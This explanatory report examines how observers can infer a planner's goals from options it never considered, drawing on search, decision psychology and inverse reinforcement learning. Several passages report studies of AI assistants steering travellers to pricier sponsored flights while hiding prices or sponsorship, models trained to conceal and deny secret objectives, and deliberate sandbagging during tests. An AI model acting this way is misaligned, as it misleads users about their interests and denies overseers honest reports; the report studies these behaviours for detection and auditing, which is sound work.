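# Inferring a planner's objectives from the options it never considered

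## What does it mean that a planner never considered an option?

A planner is any system that chooses actions by generating possible plans and judging their outcomes. A chess engine is a planner because it plays out lines of moves internally before choosing a move. So is a person working out how to get home after missing a train, and so is a language model that sketches a few approaches to a programming task before picking one. A planner's objective, or goal, is whatever its choices promote. A chess engine's objective is known because someone wrote it down, but observers often have to infer the objectives of people and language models. They usually start from what the planner did, but this report is about what they can infer from the plans it cut short, never looked at, or never mentioned.

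In this section, "option" has its everyday sense of anything open to the planner, whether or not the planner ever considered it. The planner's choice set contains only the options it actually chose from, and is nearly always far smaller than the full set of options. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) instead defines an option as a mental representation of something the agent might decide to do. Under that definition, a tourist can have the option of seeing a painting tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed, but a real possibility that never occurs to the tourist is not an option, because nobody can act on a possibility they don't see. That definition is useful in psychology, but it makes "an option the planner never considered" close to a contradiction.

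### Why no planner looks at everything

Possible plans form a tree. The present situation is the root, and each available action is a branch leading to a new situation, from which more branches grow. A complete plan is one path outward from the root. Computer scientists call the part that a planner explores its search tree. The problem is that the branches multiply quickly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1,200 lines of play two moves ahead (one for each side) and about 1.5 million four moves ahead.

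Ordinary errands have the same problem. *Computational Complexity of Air Travel Planning* (De Marcken, 2003) used 2001 schedules to count the possible one-way trips from San Francisco to Boston. There were about ten non-stop flights, close to 30,000 combinations if connections were allowed but the traveller still arrived the same day, and more than a billion if the traveller was willing to arrive the next day. Fares make the search harder. A planner looking for the quickest route can discard a slow way of reaching Denver once it has found a fast one, but a planner looking for the cheapest ticket can't discard an expensive-looking first leg, because the price depends on the whole sequence of flights and that leg may belong to a cheap fare.

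Every planner has a search budget, the number of states or plans it can examine before it acts. A flight search engine might examine thousands or millions of routes in the time a customer will wait, but it won't examine a billion.

Planners also save effort by ruling out many plans at once. *What's General-Purpose Search*, an essay on how people and machines look for plans, gives the example of a trip to the grocery store. A busy person checks the calendar, finds a free hour, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Choosing the hour rules out every plan at any other hour, without the person considering those plans individually. The essay argues that shortcuts like this tend to depend much more on the environment than on the exact goal. Someone short of time, for instance, will start from the calendar whether they want groceries, exercise or a film. The essay relies on examples rather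 than measurements, but if it is roughly right, a large share of the plans a planner skips are ones it would have skipped whatever its goal.

### Five ways for a flight to go missing

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel assistant for a flight from San Francisco to Boston, and the assistant offers three itineraries. Later the traveller finds the day's cheapest direct flight on an airline's own site, and it is cheaper and faster than all three. The traveller asks about other dates, and the assistant never offers that airline's cheap direct flight. What can the traveller infer about the assistant's goals?

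The assistant may have been unable to produce the flight. Search engines depend on data from the airlines, and de Marcken notes that they often have to negotiate access carrier by carrier. If the assistant's data doesn't include this carrier, the flight is an unrepresented option, and we can't infer anything about the assistant's objectives from its absence. At most, we can infer something about whoever decided which data to buy.

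The assistant may instead have had the data but stopped searching too soon, which makes the flight an unvisited option. An observer then learns about the search budget and the order of the search. That order might reflect a goal, for example if the assistant starts with the airlines that pay it best, but it might equally be alphabetical. This explanation is a bit strained for a direct flight, because there are only ten or so and almost any sensible budget would cover them. It is much more plausible for a cheap two-stop itinerary somewhere among the 30,000.

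A pruned option is one that a rule or bound removed before the assistant fully evaluated it. Suppose the flight leaves at 5:50 in the morning and the assistant drops every departure before seven. What this shows about the assistant's objectives depends on where the rule came from. A rule against early departures is a guess about travellers in general, and an assistant with quite different objectives might use it too. But a rule that drops every airline paying no commission would be about as revealing as an outright refusal to consider the traveller's interests.

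In the case of a rejected option, the assistant compared the direct flight with others and scored it lower. This case is the best evidence about values because the objective itself determined the result. Since the flight was both cheaper and faster, something besides price and time must have outweighed them. That could be commission, but also refund terms, luggage or punctuality.

Choices are easiest to interpret when the observer knows that the chooser saw every option. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real properties in New York, and inferred from their picks how much weight each model gave to price, quality and brand. The average nightly price of the hotels they picked ranged from $247 to $393 depending on the model. Differences in what the models found can't explain that gap, because they all had the same lists.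 However, some of the weaker models kept picking whichever hotel was in a particular position in the list, and that habit doesn't show whether a model prefers cheap hotels.

Lastly, the assistant may have found the flight, or could easily have found it, and left it out of the answer. Such a withheld option points to some objective that the omission serves, though not necessarily a sinister one. For example, the assistant may have been instructed to keep its answers short.

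In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case. They gave 23 language models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a standing instruction that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model received a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Ignorance or a short search can't explain these recommendations, because the cheap flight was in the prompt.

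In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, but had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, which suggests the models could compare the fares. The result is also evidence against a stable preference for expensive flights, because one short request from the user almost eliminated the effect. The operator's instruction had pushed the models towards sponsors, and they mostly followed whoever had framed the task.

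A real traveller sees much less than these experimenters did. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes booking sites whose assistants compress a page of options into one sentence of advice while earning different commissions on different bookings. On a ranked list, the site can tag an entry as sponsored so that the reader can discount it, but a single sentence of advice has no entries to tag. The traveller can't tell the five cases apart, because in each one they see only some recommendations, none of which is a direct flight.

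### When an absence counts as evidence

A travel assistant may never propose a cheap direct flight because the flight is missing from its data. Even an assistant whose only objective was low fares would leave it out, so the omission does not show that the assistant doesn't want the traveller to have that flight.

The absence of an option is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the absence is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the absence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the absence doesn't help decide between the two, however striking it looks. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the observer should shift belief toward the hypothesis that makes the absence more probable.

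Suppose the assistant serves either the traveller or its own commission, and the airline is in its data. To use invented numbers, an assistant serving the traveller might still omit the flight one time in twenty, because of a clumsy rule or a short search, while one serving its commission would omit it four times in five.

| What the observer knows | Chance of absence if it serves the traveller | Chance of absence if it serves commission | Likelihood ratio |
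|---|---|---|---|
| Airline is not in the data, one request | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Airline is in the data, one request | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Even odds that the airline is in the data, one request | 52.5% | 90% | 1.7 |
| Even odds that the airline is in the data, ten requests, absent every time | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

A 50% chance that the airline is missing from the data lowers the ratio from 16 to 1.7. More surprisingly, the last row shows that ten consecutive absences are weaker evidence of commission-seeking than one, because an unbroken run is what a missing airline would produce. This result assumes that the ten requests are independent when the airline is in the data. Even if the assistant suppressed the flight every time, the ratio would rise only to 2.

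Collecting more omissions is therefore a poor use of effort until the observer has ruled out ignorance. Asking the assistant about the flight by name would help. If it promptly quotes the right fare, the airline is in its data, and the earlier omissions become strong evidence. They would be weaker evidence if one cause, such as the rule against early departures, explained all ten.

A high ratio doesn't settle the matter either. If only one assistant in a hundred chases commission, a ratio of 16 raises the probability that this one does from 1% to about 14%, which is high enough to justify investigating but far too low to conclude that it does.

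Silence about a plan can even be evidence that the planner wants it, because a planner with something to hide has most reason to leave out the plan it favours. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a study of when people may fairly infer something from a source's failure to speak, argues that the informative cases are those in which the source's motives conflict. The source would like its audience to believe a claim but also has to be accurate, so when it says nothing, the listener can infer that it does not believe the claim.

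The booking assistants tested by Wu and colleagues at least fit that pattern. In a second test, the user asked to book a non-sponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The experimenters detected no false factual claims about either flight. But when models raised the sponsored flight, they concealed prices 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Some of those omissions may just be brevity, so the rate under a neutral instruction matters as much as the rate under a commercial one.

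### Values and sandbagging

Observers may take a missing option as evidence of the planner's values, meaning what it was trying to bring about, or as evidence that it is sandbagging, meaning that it is strategically performing worse than it could. Suppose a company tests the travel assistant before letting it spend money without approval, and the assistant turns up only expensive itineraries. To infer something about its values, an observer has to rule out that it never found the cheap flight, whereas to infer sandbagging, they have to rule out that it was unable to find it. If the assistant stopped searching early, the missing flight is weak evidence about what it prefers. But if it stopped early on purpose because it was being tested, it was sandbagging, even though it never saw the flight.

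The main reason to look beyond a planner's actions, to the options it never considered, is that the actions fit too many goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of turning goals into actions, including any biases. They prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given suitable biases. A traveller who always books cheap flights may like saving money and be good at it, or may want to overspend and reliably do the opposite. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, they argue, because the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one. The observer therefore needs assumptions that the behaviour alone can't supply.

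*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this ambiguity is harmless if every goal that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. It matters when those goals would lead to different results in situations the observer hasn't seen yet. A record of which options the planner considered and which it skipped gives evidence about how it turns goals into actions, which the finished actions alone leave open. The observer still has to make some assumption to link the record to a goal, but has more evidence to work with.

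The other obvious shortcut is to ask the planner. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave the language model GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks along with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The model never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly. After the researchers trained it on 770 short examples, half of them admissions of a simple factual error, it confessed almost every time. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models do not confess to when asked. Both projects show that a model's denial is weak evidence if it has reason to conceal its goals. Because the researchers set up the concealment themselves, the results don't show how often models in ordinary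 use hide their goals.

Confessions can be wrong too. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to an ordinary model with no implanted hidden objective. The model falsely confessed on four of them, including by saying that it had a hidden objective.

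## Do the options that come to mind reflect an agent's values?

A planner can deny having a goal, but it may have less control over which options occur to it. If someone short of money thinks of borrowing from a friend but never of stealing from one, that seems to show something about their character even before they choose. Whether it does depends on how options come to mind, and the best evidence about that comes from experiments on people.

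Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggest that this bias exists mainly because it helps people make decisions. If they are right, the options that come to mind carry information about values, though an action that is generally valuable can still be useless in a particular situation.

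### Dinner after dental surgery

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 participants. They distinguish two estimates of how good an action is. A stored general value averages how the action turned out on many past occasions. It is quick to look up but doesn't reflect anything unusual about the present. A person works out a task-specific value by thinking through what would happen this time. They hypothesized that stored value determines which options come to mind, and task-specific value determines which of them the person picks.

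In the first experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to say what they would cook for dinner. Then they listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had dismissed at once, and rated each one for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders. Because the restrictions were so odd, how much people liked a food hardly correlated with how well it suited the orders (0.07).

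Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below, so a third of what people thought of was a poor answer to the question. Of their final choices, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below. When Morris and colleagues put both ratings into one statistical model, liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Suitability strongly predicted the final choice, while liking had no clear effect.

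People tend to eat what they like, so they might just think of the foods they eat most often. A follow-up experiment also asked how often people ate each food, and liking still predicted which foods came to mind much better than frequency did.

The weakness of the dinner experiments is that nobody knows which foods failed to come to mind. If people like most of the dinners they know, they will also like most of the ones they think of, whatever the mechanism. Morris and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with the months of the year, which are a short, complete list. Participants first played 132 rounds of a game in which each month was randomly assigned a value between 1 and 12 points. Then, with money at stake, they had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The experimenters stressed that the points from the game were irrelevant to this new task.

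In three experiments, months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. The effect was small. The trend in the first of these experiments implies that the odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a 12-point month as for a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether the participant chose it.

Other results make it harder to treat the options that come to mind as a ranking of what someone likes. The very worst months were also slightly more likely to come to mind, perhaps because extremes are memorable. In another experiment, half the participants learned about months that only lost them points, and for those participants, a month's value had no detectable effect on whether it came to mind.

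People also can't easily stop thinking of options they like, even when they are looking for bad ones. Morris and colleagues asked some participants which dinner they would least want someone to cook for them, and others which they would most want. The first group was over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as the second group was to think of one they disliked. This may be partly because people know more dinners they like. A version about months had results in the same direction, but they were significant in only one of its two rounds of data.

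### When the missing option reflects the past

Suppose a travel agent has spent ten years booking trips for business travellers, who would never take an overnight coach. The agent now has a student as a client and wants to save the student money. The overnight coach may still not come to mind, because it didn't suit the agent's previous clients. An observer who saw the omission might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about the student's budget.

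As with the missing flight, mentioning the coach by name helps. If the agent books it straight away, the coach had just not come to mind. If the agent turns it down, that is better evidence of what the agent wants now than its failure to consider the coach. The months experiments support this test, since the old points affected what people thought of but apparently not what they picked.

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, wrote the idea down as a two-step model. The agent first draws a small number of options, without putting any back. On the first draw, the probability of getting option i is

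P(i) = exp(β × past value of i) / Σⱼ exp(β × past value of j)

where the sum runs over every option and β sets how strongly past value matters. If β is 0, all options are equally likely. If β is 0.3, an option with a past value of 9 is about eleven times as likely as an option with a past value of 1. In the second step, the agent works out the current value of each option it has drawn, and chooses among them with a formula of the same shape that uses current value instead.

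Current value doesn't affect the first step, in which options come to mind. Two agents with the same history but opposite present goals would therefore be equally likely to leave out any given option, so the likelihood ratio between their goals is 1. An observer could use the omission only to distinguish agents with different histories. An observer who doesn't know the agent's history can still learn a little about its present goals from the omission, because what was good in the past is usually still good.

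That correlation also makes planning this way sensible. Phillips and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 options each. When the correlation between past and current value was 0.75, agents that drew ten options and evaluated only those did almost twice as well as agents that acted on past value alone, and nearly as well as if they had evaluated all 1,000.

Real people fitted the model less closely. Participants learned point values for fourteen common nouns and then answered questions such as which of the words had the most vertical lines in its letters. In the best of the models that Phillips and colleagues compared, past value did affect which words came to mind. But it carried only 17% of the weight on average, and it had hardly any influence on about half of the 205 participants in the analysis. The rest of the weight went to how well the word answered the current question, which Phillips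 and colleagues think people judged by a rough cue such as the word's length.

This differs a good deal from the dinner experiment, where general liking mattered most, perhaps because people can search their memory by some features and not by others. For example, people can fairly easily think of long words when asked, but hardly anyone can recall months by their third letter. An observer should therefore ask whether the planner could quickly search for what matters now. If it could, a good option that never came up is somewhat better evidence about the planner's present goal.

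Participants in the same experiment also judged whether each of the fourteen nouns had been a possible choice in the points game, and all of them had been. Those who had to answer quickly tended to call the low-value words impossible, and did so much more than for high-value words. Those who had to wait before answering showed no such tendency. Phillips and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people in a hurry also describe immoral or irrational actions as impossible. So someone who quickly says they had no alternative may only mean that the alternative was unattractive. Anyone trying to identify a person's unrepresented options should give that person time to think.

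### Declining to look at a temptation

In these experiments, some options didn't come to mind, though no one had decided to leave them out. People also avoid considering some options on purpose, and others notice. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, even if both end up proofreading it.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this with a game in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). At the start of each round, Player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she could gain by betraying Player 2 in that round. The amount is low (L) with probability p > 1/2 and high (H) otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or betray. Player 2 sees both decisions and either ends or continues the relationship. If Player 2 continues it, there is another round with probability w.

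Cooperating earns Player 1 an amount a, which is less than either L or H, and benefits Player 2. Betrayal harms Player 2 so badly that he would rather have no partner than one who betrays him whenever the temptation is high.

Suppose Player 2 leaves anyone who opens the envelope or betrays him. If Player 1 always cooperates without looking, she can expect to earn a + aw + aw² and so on, which adds up to a/(1 − w). If she opens the envelope, the relationship is over anyway, so she may as well take whatever is inside. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, when

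a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

If Player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only after a betrayal, she can look every time and wait for a high temptation. Cooperation then lasts only if a/(1 − w) ≥ H, which is harder to satisfy.

Suppose a is 1 and w is 0.8, so that a lasting relationship is worth 5 to Player 1. Suppose also that the temptation is 2 nine times out of ten and 12 the rest of the time, which averages 3. Since 5 is more than 3, she does better by never looking than by looking and losing the relationship. But if she could look without losing the relationship, she would betray him the first time the temptation was 12. In cases like this one, Player 2 can rely on a partner only if she doesn't look.

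Here an unvisited option is informative because Player 1 could easily have visited it. Hoffman and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain taboos. People think badly of a parent who even considers selling a child, and worse the longer the parent considers it, because anyone who weighs the price might accept a high enough one. The model predicts that nobody will mind a partner who calculates if temptations are never large or betrayal does little harm.

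*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same reasoning to a game without repeated rounds. People who don't look at the payoffs show that a large temptation won't sway them, which makes them more attractive partners.

In their repeated game, Hoffman and colleagues assume that Player 1 can't look while appearing not to. They defend this by pointing out that people reveal that they are looking through the questions they ask and how long they take to answer. The assumption fails for any planner that can search in private, so such a planner's apparent failure to look proves little.

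A planner that knows it is being watched also has a reason to decide in a way that impresses the observer. Two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016) found that people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. They also found that people who cooperated this way really were more trustworthy than those who calculated first. However, FORRT's entry on the paper, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a single attempt to repeat the study, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. This doesn't affect the mathematics of the game, but it weakens the evidence that people actually behave this way.

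### Good reasons to leave out the best option

Player 1 gains from not looking because Player 2 trusts her more. A person can also have reasons not to consider an option even when no one is watching. In *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options*, Seidman (2020) argues that this can be true even of the option they have most reason to take, all things considered. The most interesting cases involve losses that nothing of the same kind could make up for.

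Suppose a musician is behind on her rent and owns a violin that belonged to her late father. Selling it would bring in money, but she could never replace it. Seidman holds that in such cases it is reasonable to begin with "no-regrets" options, which here might be extra teaching or a cheaper flat. She should look further only when sticking to those options has become intolerable. She might therefore go for months without considering the sale, even if selling would be best.

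Seidman's rule seems to avoid the worry that nobody can know when to widen the search without first looking at what they have excluded. The musician looks further because the teaching and the flat-hunting are going badly, and she can judge how badly without putting a price on the violin.

She never considered selling the violin, but an observer could easily assume that she did and decided it was a bad deal. Her failure to consider it is evidence of how much she values the violin. If that is why the option didn't come to mind, she should start thinking about selling once her situation gets bad enough. But she won't think of it, however desperate she becomes, if she doesn't know that anyone buys old violins. Watching whether she considers selling as the pressure rises may therefore help an observer tell which explanation is right.

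Earlier decisions can close off options too. Seidman's older paper *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation* treats caring about something as setting a boundary on deliberation. It builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions impose a "filter of admissibility" on the options an agent will consider. Someone who has already decided to fly on Friday won't look at Saturday's flights, however cheap they are. That omission is evidence of the earlier decision, but only weak evidence of how much they care about money.

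### Do values generate plans or only grade them?

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have had a similar debate. In one model, all of a planner's values are in a grader. Something proposes plans, the grader scores them, and the planner carries out the plan with the highest score. If planners work like that, an observer can't learn anything about their values from a plan that never reached the grader.

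Proponents of shard theory think this picture is wrong about people and a bad design for AI systems. They define a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Past rewards usually build up these influences. Liking sweets might consist of thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one, or making sweets a subgoal when hungry and near a shop. These dispositions act while the person is deciding what to think about, so they affect which plans the person comes up with.

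In one of their illustrations, a boy who cares about working hard meets his friends outside school, where they are discussing a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths, so he looks for a way out. He asks one of them about the homework and walks off. His concern for hard work made him think of leaving, without him having to score every possible way of spending the morning.

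The proponents believe this makes such planners safer because of the optimiser's curse. If a planner's scores contain errors, the plan with the highest score is probably overrated, and the problem grows with the number of plans compared. For example, suppose all the plans are equally good and each score is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of three plans will be overrated by about 0.85 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by about 3.2. A search through every imaginable plan would be far worse, because some plans would score well only by exploiting errors in the scoring. A planner that thinks up a handful of plans, guided by its values, has no reason to look for those.

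Critics replied that considering only a few plans doesn't make a planner safe. If those few plans are good, something must already have selected them from a huge number of possibilities, and it may have used the wrong criterion. For example, if a trainer who wants an AI system to make diamonds accidentally rewarded it for producing pictures of diamonds, the system would think up plans for making pictures.

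Proponents answered that values don't have to be perfect to work, and that two people can love their mothers without loving them in exactly the same way. The critics accepted that losing a few dispositions would do little harm, but they were worried about dispositions aimed at the wrong target, which the reply doesn't really address.

The more important disagreement for inferring a planner's goals is over how much this early selection depends on the goal. A program solving a maze can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls, and this method works for any two points in the maze. If most shortcuts are this general, as in the grocery-shopping example, skipped plans reveal little about goals. The opposing argument is that training for a single purpose favours shortcuts that suit only that purpose, because they save the most effort. Skipped plans would then reveal a lot about what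 the training rewarded.

In the experiments on people, randomly assigned points changed which months came to mind, so value affects which options people think of. But the points came from a game that was already over, and participants knew the points were irrelevant. Anyone who treated a person's options as a record of their current goals would therefore mistake old values for current ones.

Planners that can reflect on their own habits raise a further difficulty for shard theory. Suppose the hard-working boy spends a term on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother, doing his lessons from recorded videos. The situations that used to prompt him to work are gone, and he has no habits for dealing with the new distractions. A critic of shard theory pointed out that the boy could still make working hard an explicit goal, try to foresee what will distract him, and set himself rules against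 it. A defender replied that the boy's decision to adopt that goal must come from dispositions he already has.

Even if the defender is right, the options the boy now thinks of should fit his present aim more closely than his old classroom habits would have. So an observer may learn more about a planner's current goals from the options it leaves out in an unfamiliar situation, after time to reflect, than from those it leaves out when acting quickly in a familiar one. But a planner in an unfamiliar situation is also more likely not to know its options.

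## What do choices reveal when the observer does not know what was considered?

An observer who sees only a planner's choices can try inverse planning, which means working out what goals would have led to those choices. Suppose someone walks past two cafés and has lunch in a third. The observer looks for goals that would make the third café worth the extra walk, such as wanting its soup. AI researchers often call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they write a goal as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the planner wants it.

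An observer can infer a planner's goal by comparing the option it chose with the options it turned down. But someone who walked past two cafés while looking at their phone and never noticed them didn't turn them down. To infer the goal correctly, the observer needs to know which options the planner considered (the choice set), and usually has to guess.

### Unseen options that look rejected

Much of the work on inferring goals assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing option c is

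P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / Σ exp(β × value of c′)

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, including c itself. As in the formula for which options come to mind, β sets how strongly value matters, so a higher β means a more reliable chooser.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule. Their belief in a goal after seeing the choice is proportional to their prior belief multiplied by the probability of that choice under that goal. The options the planner didn't choose affect the result only through the sum in that probability's denominator. If the observer includes an option the planner never saw, the calculation treats it as rejected.

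Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If the robot assumes she saw both, it will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

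Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shopper likes either flashy packaging or a bargain. If she likes flashy packaging, the flashy pack is worth 2 to her and the cheap one 0. If she likes a bargain, the values are reversed. The robot starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, and β is 1. If she saw both packs, the probability that she buys the flashy one is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, if she likes flashy packaging, and e⁰/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.12, if she likes a bargain. But if she saw only the flashy pack and had to buy something, she buys it whatever her goal.

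| What the robot assumes she saw | Chance of buying the flashy pack if she likes flashy packaging | Chance if she likes a bargain | Robot's belief that she likes flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both packs | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only the flashy pack | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Even odds that she saw the cheap pack | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The uncertain robot wouldn't learn much more from a more careful shopper. Even if she always bought the better of two packs she had seen, one purchase would raise the robot's belief only to 0.67.

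Watching her for longer doesn't help either, for the same reason that ten missing flights were weaker evidence than one. Suppose she buys the flashy pack five weeks in a row. A robot that starts out thinking she is equally likely to always see the cheap pack or never see it ends up with a probability of 0.60 that she likes flashy packaging, slightly lower than after one purchase. A robot that is sure she saw both packs every time becomes more than 99.99% confident that she likes it.

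Shoppers sometimes leave out options that an observer might assume they considered. In *Bounded Rationality I*, a set of lecture notes, Dean (2022) describes a study that used the browsing records of 152,000 people to see which online bookshops buyers had visited in the week before they bought a book. On average, buyers didn't visit all the shops, and 37% of the time they didn't buy from the cheapest one. Someone who had only the receipts might conclude that these buyers didn't care much about price.

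### How much harm a wrong choice set does

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to find out how much these mistakes matter. A simulated person showed a robot how to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. Some squares contained lava. The person's true reward depended on how much lava the path touched, whether it reached the goal, and how many steps it took. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal, which was 2, but had to infer how lava and extra steps affected the person's reward.

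The person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set. The robot then interpreted this path twice, once using the person's real choice set and once using a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. Regret is how much worse the second route was than the first, judged by the person's true reward. It can be negative, because a robot with the wrong choice set sometimes happens to become more confident of that reward.

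The experimenters left out cases in which the person chose a path outside the robot's assumed choice set, since the robot could then detect its mistake. They sorted the remaining errors by how the assumed set related to the person's real one, and by whether the real set contained the best path in either.

| Choice set the robot assumed | Was the best path in the person's real set? | Average regret |
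|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real one | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the real one | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the real one | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Each average comes from 24 runs across four grids. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot's mistake often did no harm. The robot tended to be overconfident about the person's goal when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many.

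When the person's real set of options contained the best path, the average benefit of assuming too many options exactly equaled the average harm of assuming too few. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors cancel out in this way if the person would choose the same path from the real set and the assumed set, and if the reverse case, with the two sets swapped, is equally likely.

For the proof, call the two sets X and Y, and let R(X) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the path as a choice from X. If X is the real set and the robot assumes Y, its regret is R(X) − R(Y). If Y is the real set and the robot assumes X, its regret is R(Y) − R(X). The two cases are equally likely, so the average regret is zero.

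This theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns an average over many errors, and a particular robot may be making only one of them. The first condition also fails in the cases that matter most here. A bargain hunter who saw both packs of peanuts would buy the cheaper one, so she wouldn't make the same choice from both sets. Nor would anyone else whose best option never came to mind.

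Results were by far the worst when the sets only partly overlapped and the person's real set lacked the best path. The largest regret was 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal. That one run accounts for half of the total, so the average of 2.059 isn't a precise estimate. Freedman and colleagues give an example of how such a large error can happen. The person has only two paths to choose from, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse path and wrongly assumes that the person could have taken several shorter and safer ones. It therefore concludes that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when the person was trying to avoid it.

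Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But they picked the choice sets in these runs at random, and people don't leave out options at random. In a fifth grid, they simulated a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the place to finish. The robot's assumed set also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through lava, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected the safe path. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for that type of error in the random runs.

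The peanut shopper is an even harder case for the advice to assume a large set. She bought the only pack she saw. If she likes bargains, that pack was the worst option for her in the robot's assumed set, so the robot's belief will shift towards the opposite of her real preference, even though its set includes everything she saw.

An observer who ignores limited attention sometimes can't find any sensible goal that fits the planner's choices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention to things like ice and traffic cones. An observer could assume that the driver notices everything and explain any odd behavior by adding a reward to the known goal. In one simple driving scenario, this was not enough to capture how the driver behaved.

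### Working out what someone considered

Economists have tried to infer a person's consideration set, the available options she pays attention to, from her choices. This requires some assumption about attention because, as Dean points out, any choices would fit a person who likes everything equally and considers only what she ends up choosing.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add one assumption, which is that taking away an option someone was ignoring doesn't change what they pay attention to. In symbols, let S be the menu of available options and Γ(S) the ones the person considers. Γ is an attention filter if, whenever y is on the menu but not in Γ(S),

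Γ(S without y) = Γ(S).

This assumption is plausible for people who don't know what they are missing. Someone who has never heard of a particular laptop won't notice when shops stop selling it. The assumption also makes sense for people who decide carefully what to examine. If a third laptop wasn't worth examining when they were ignoring a fourth, removing the fourth doesn't make the third worth examining. Common shortcuts also satisfy the assumption, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers or only the first page of search results.

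Suppose a shopper picks x from a menu that also contains y. Then y sells out, and she stops picking x even though it is still there. If she had been ignoring y, she would still be considering the same options, and since her preferences haven't changed, she would have picked x again. She didn't, so she must have considered y. Because she considered y but picked x, she prefers x to y.

Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a supermarket with two aisles and a customer who visits only the first. Suppose the shop sells four cereals, which she ranks from best to worst as rye flakes, granola, oats and muesli. Each aisle has room for two cereals. Muesli and oats go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Granola comes in a box too large to share an aisle with muesli, and rye flakes go in the first aisle only if there is room left after the other cereals have been placed.

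| In stock | In the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four cereals | Muesli and oats | Oats |
| Oats, granola and rye flakes | Oats and granola | Granola |
| Granola and rye flakes | Granola and rye flakes | Rye flakes |
| Granola and muesli | Muesli | Muesli |

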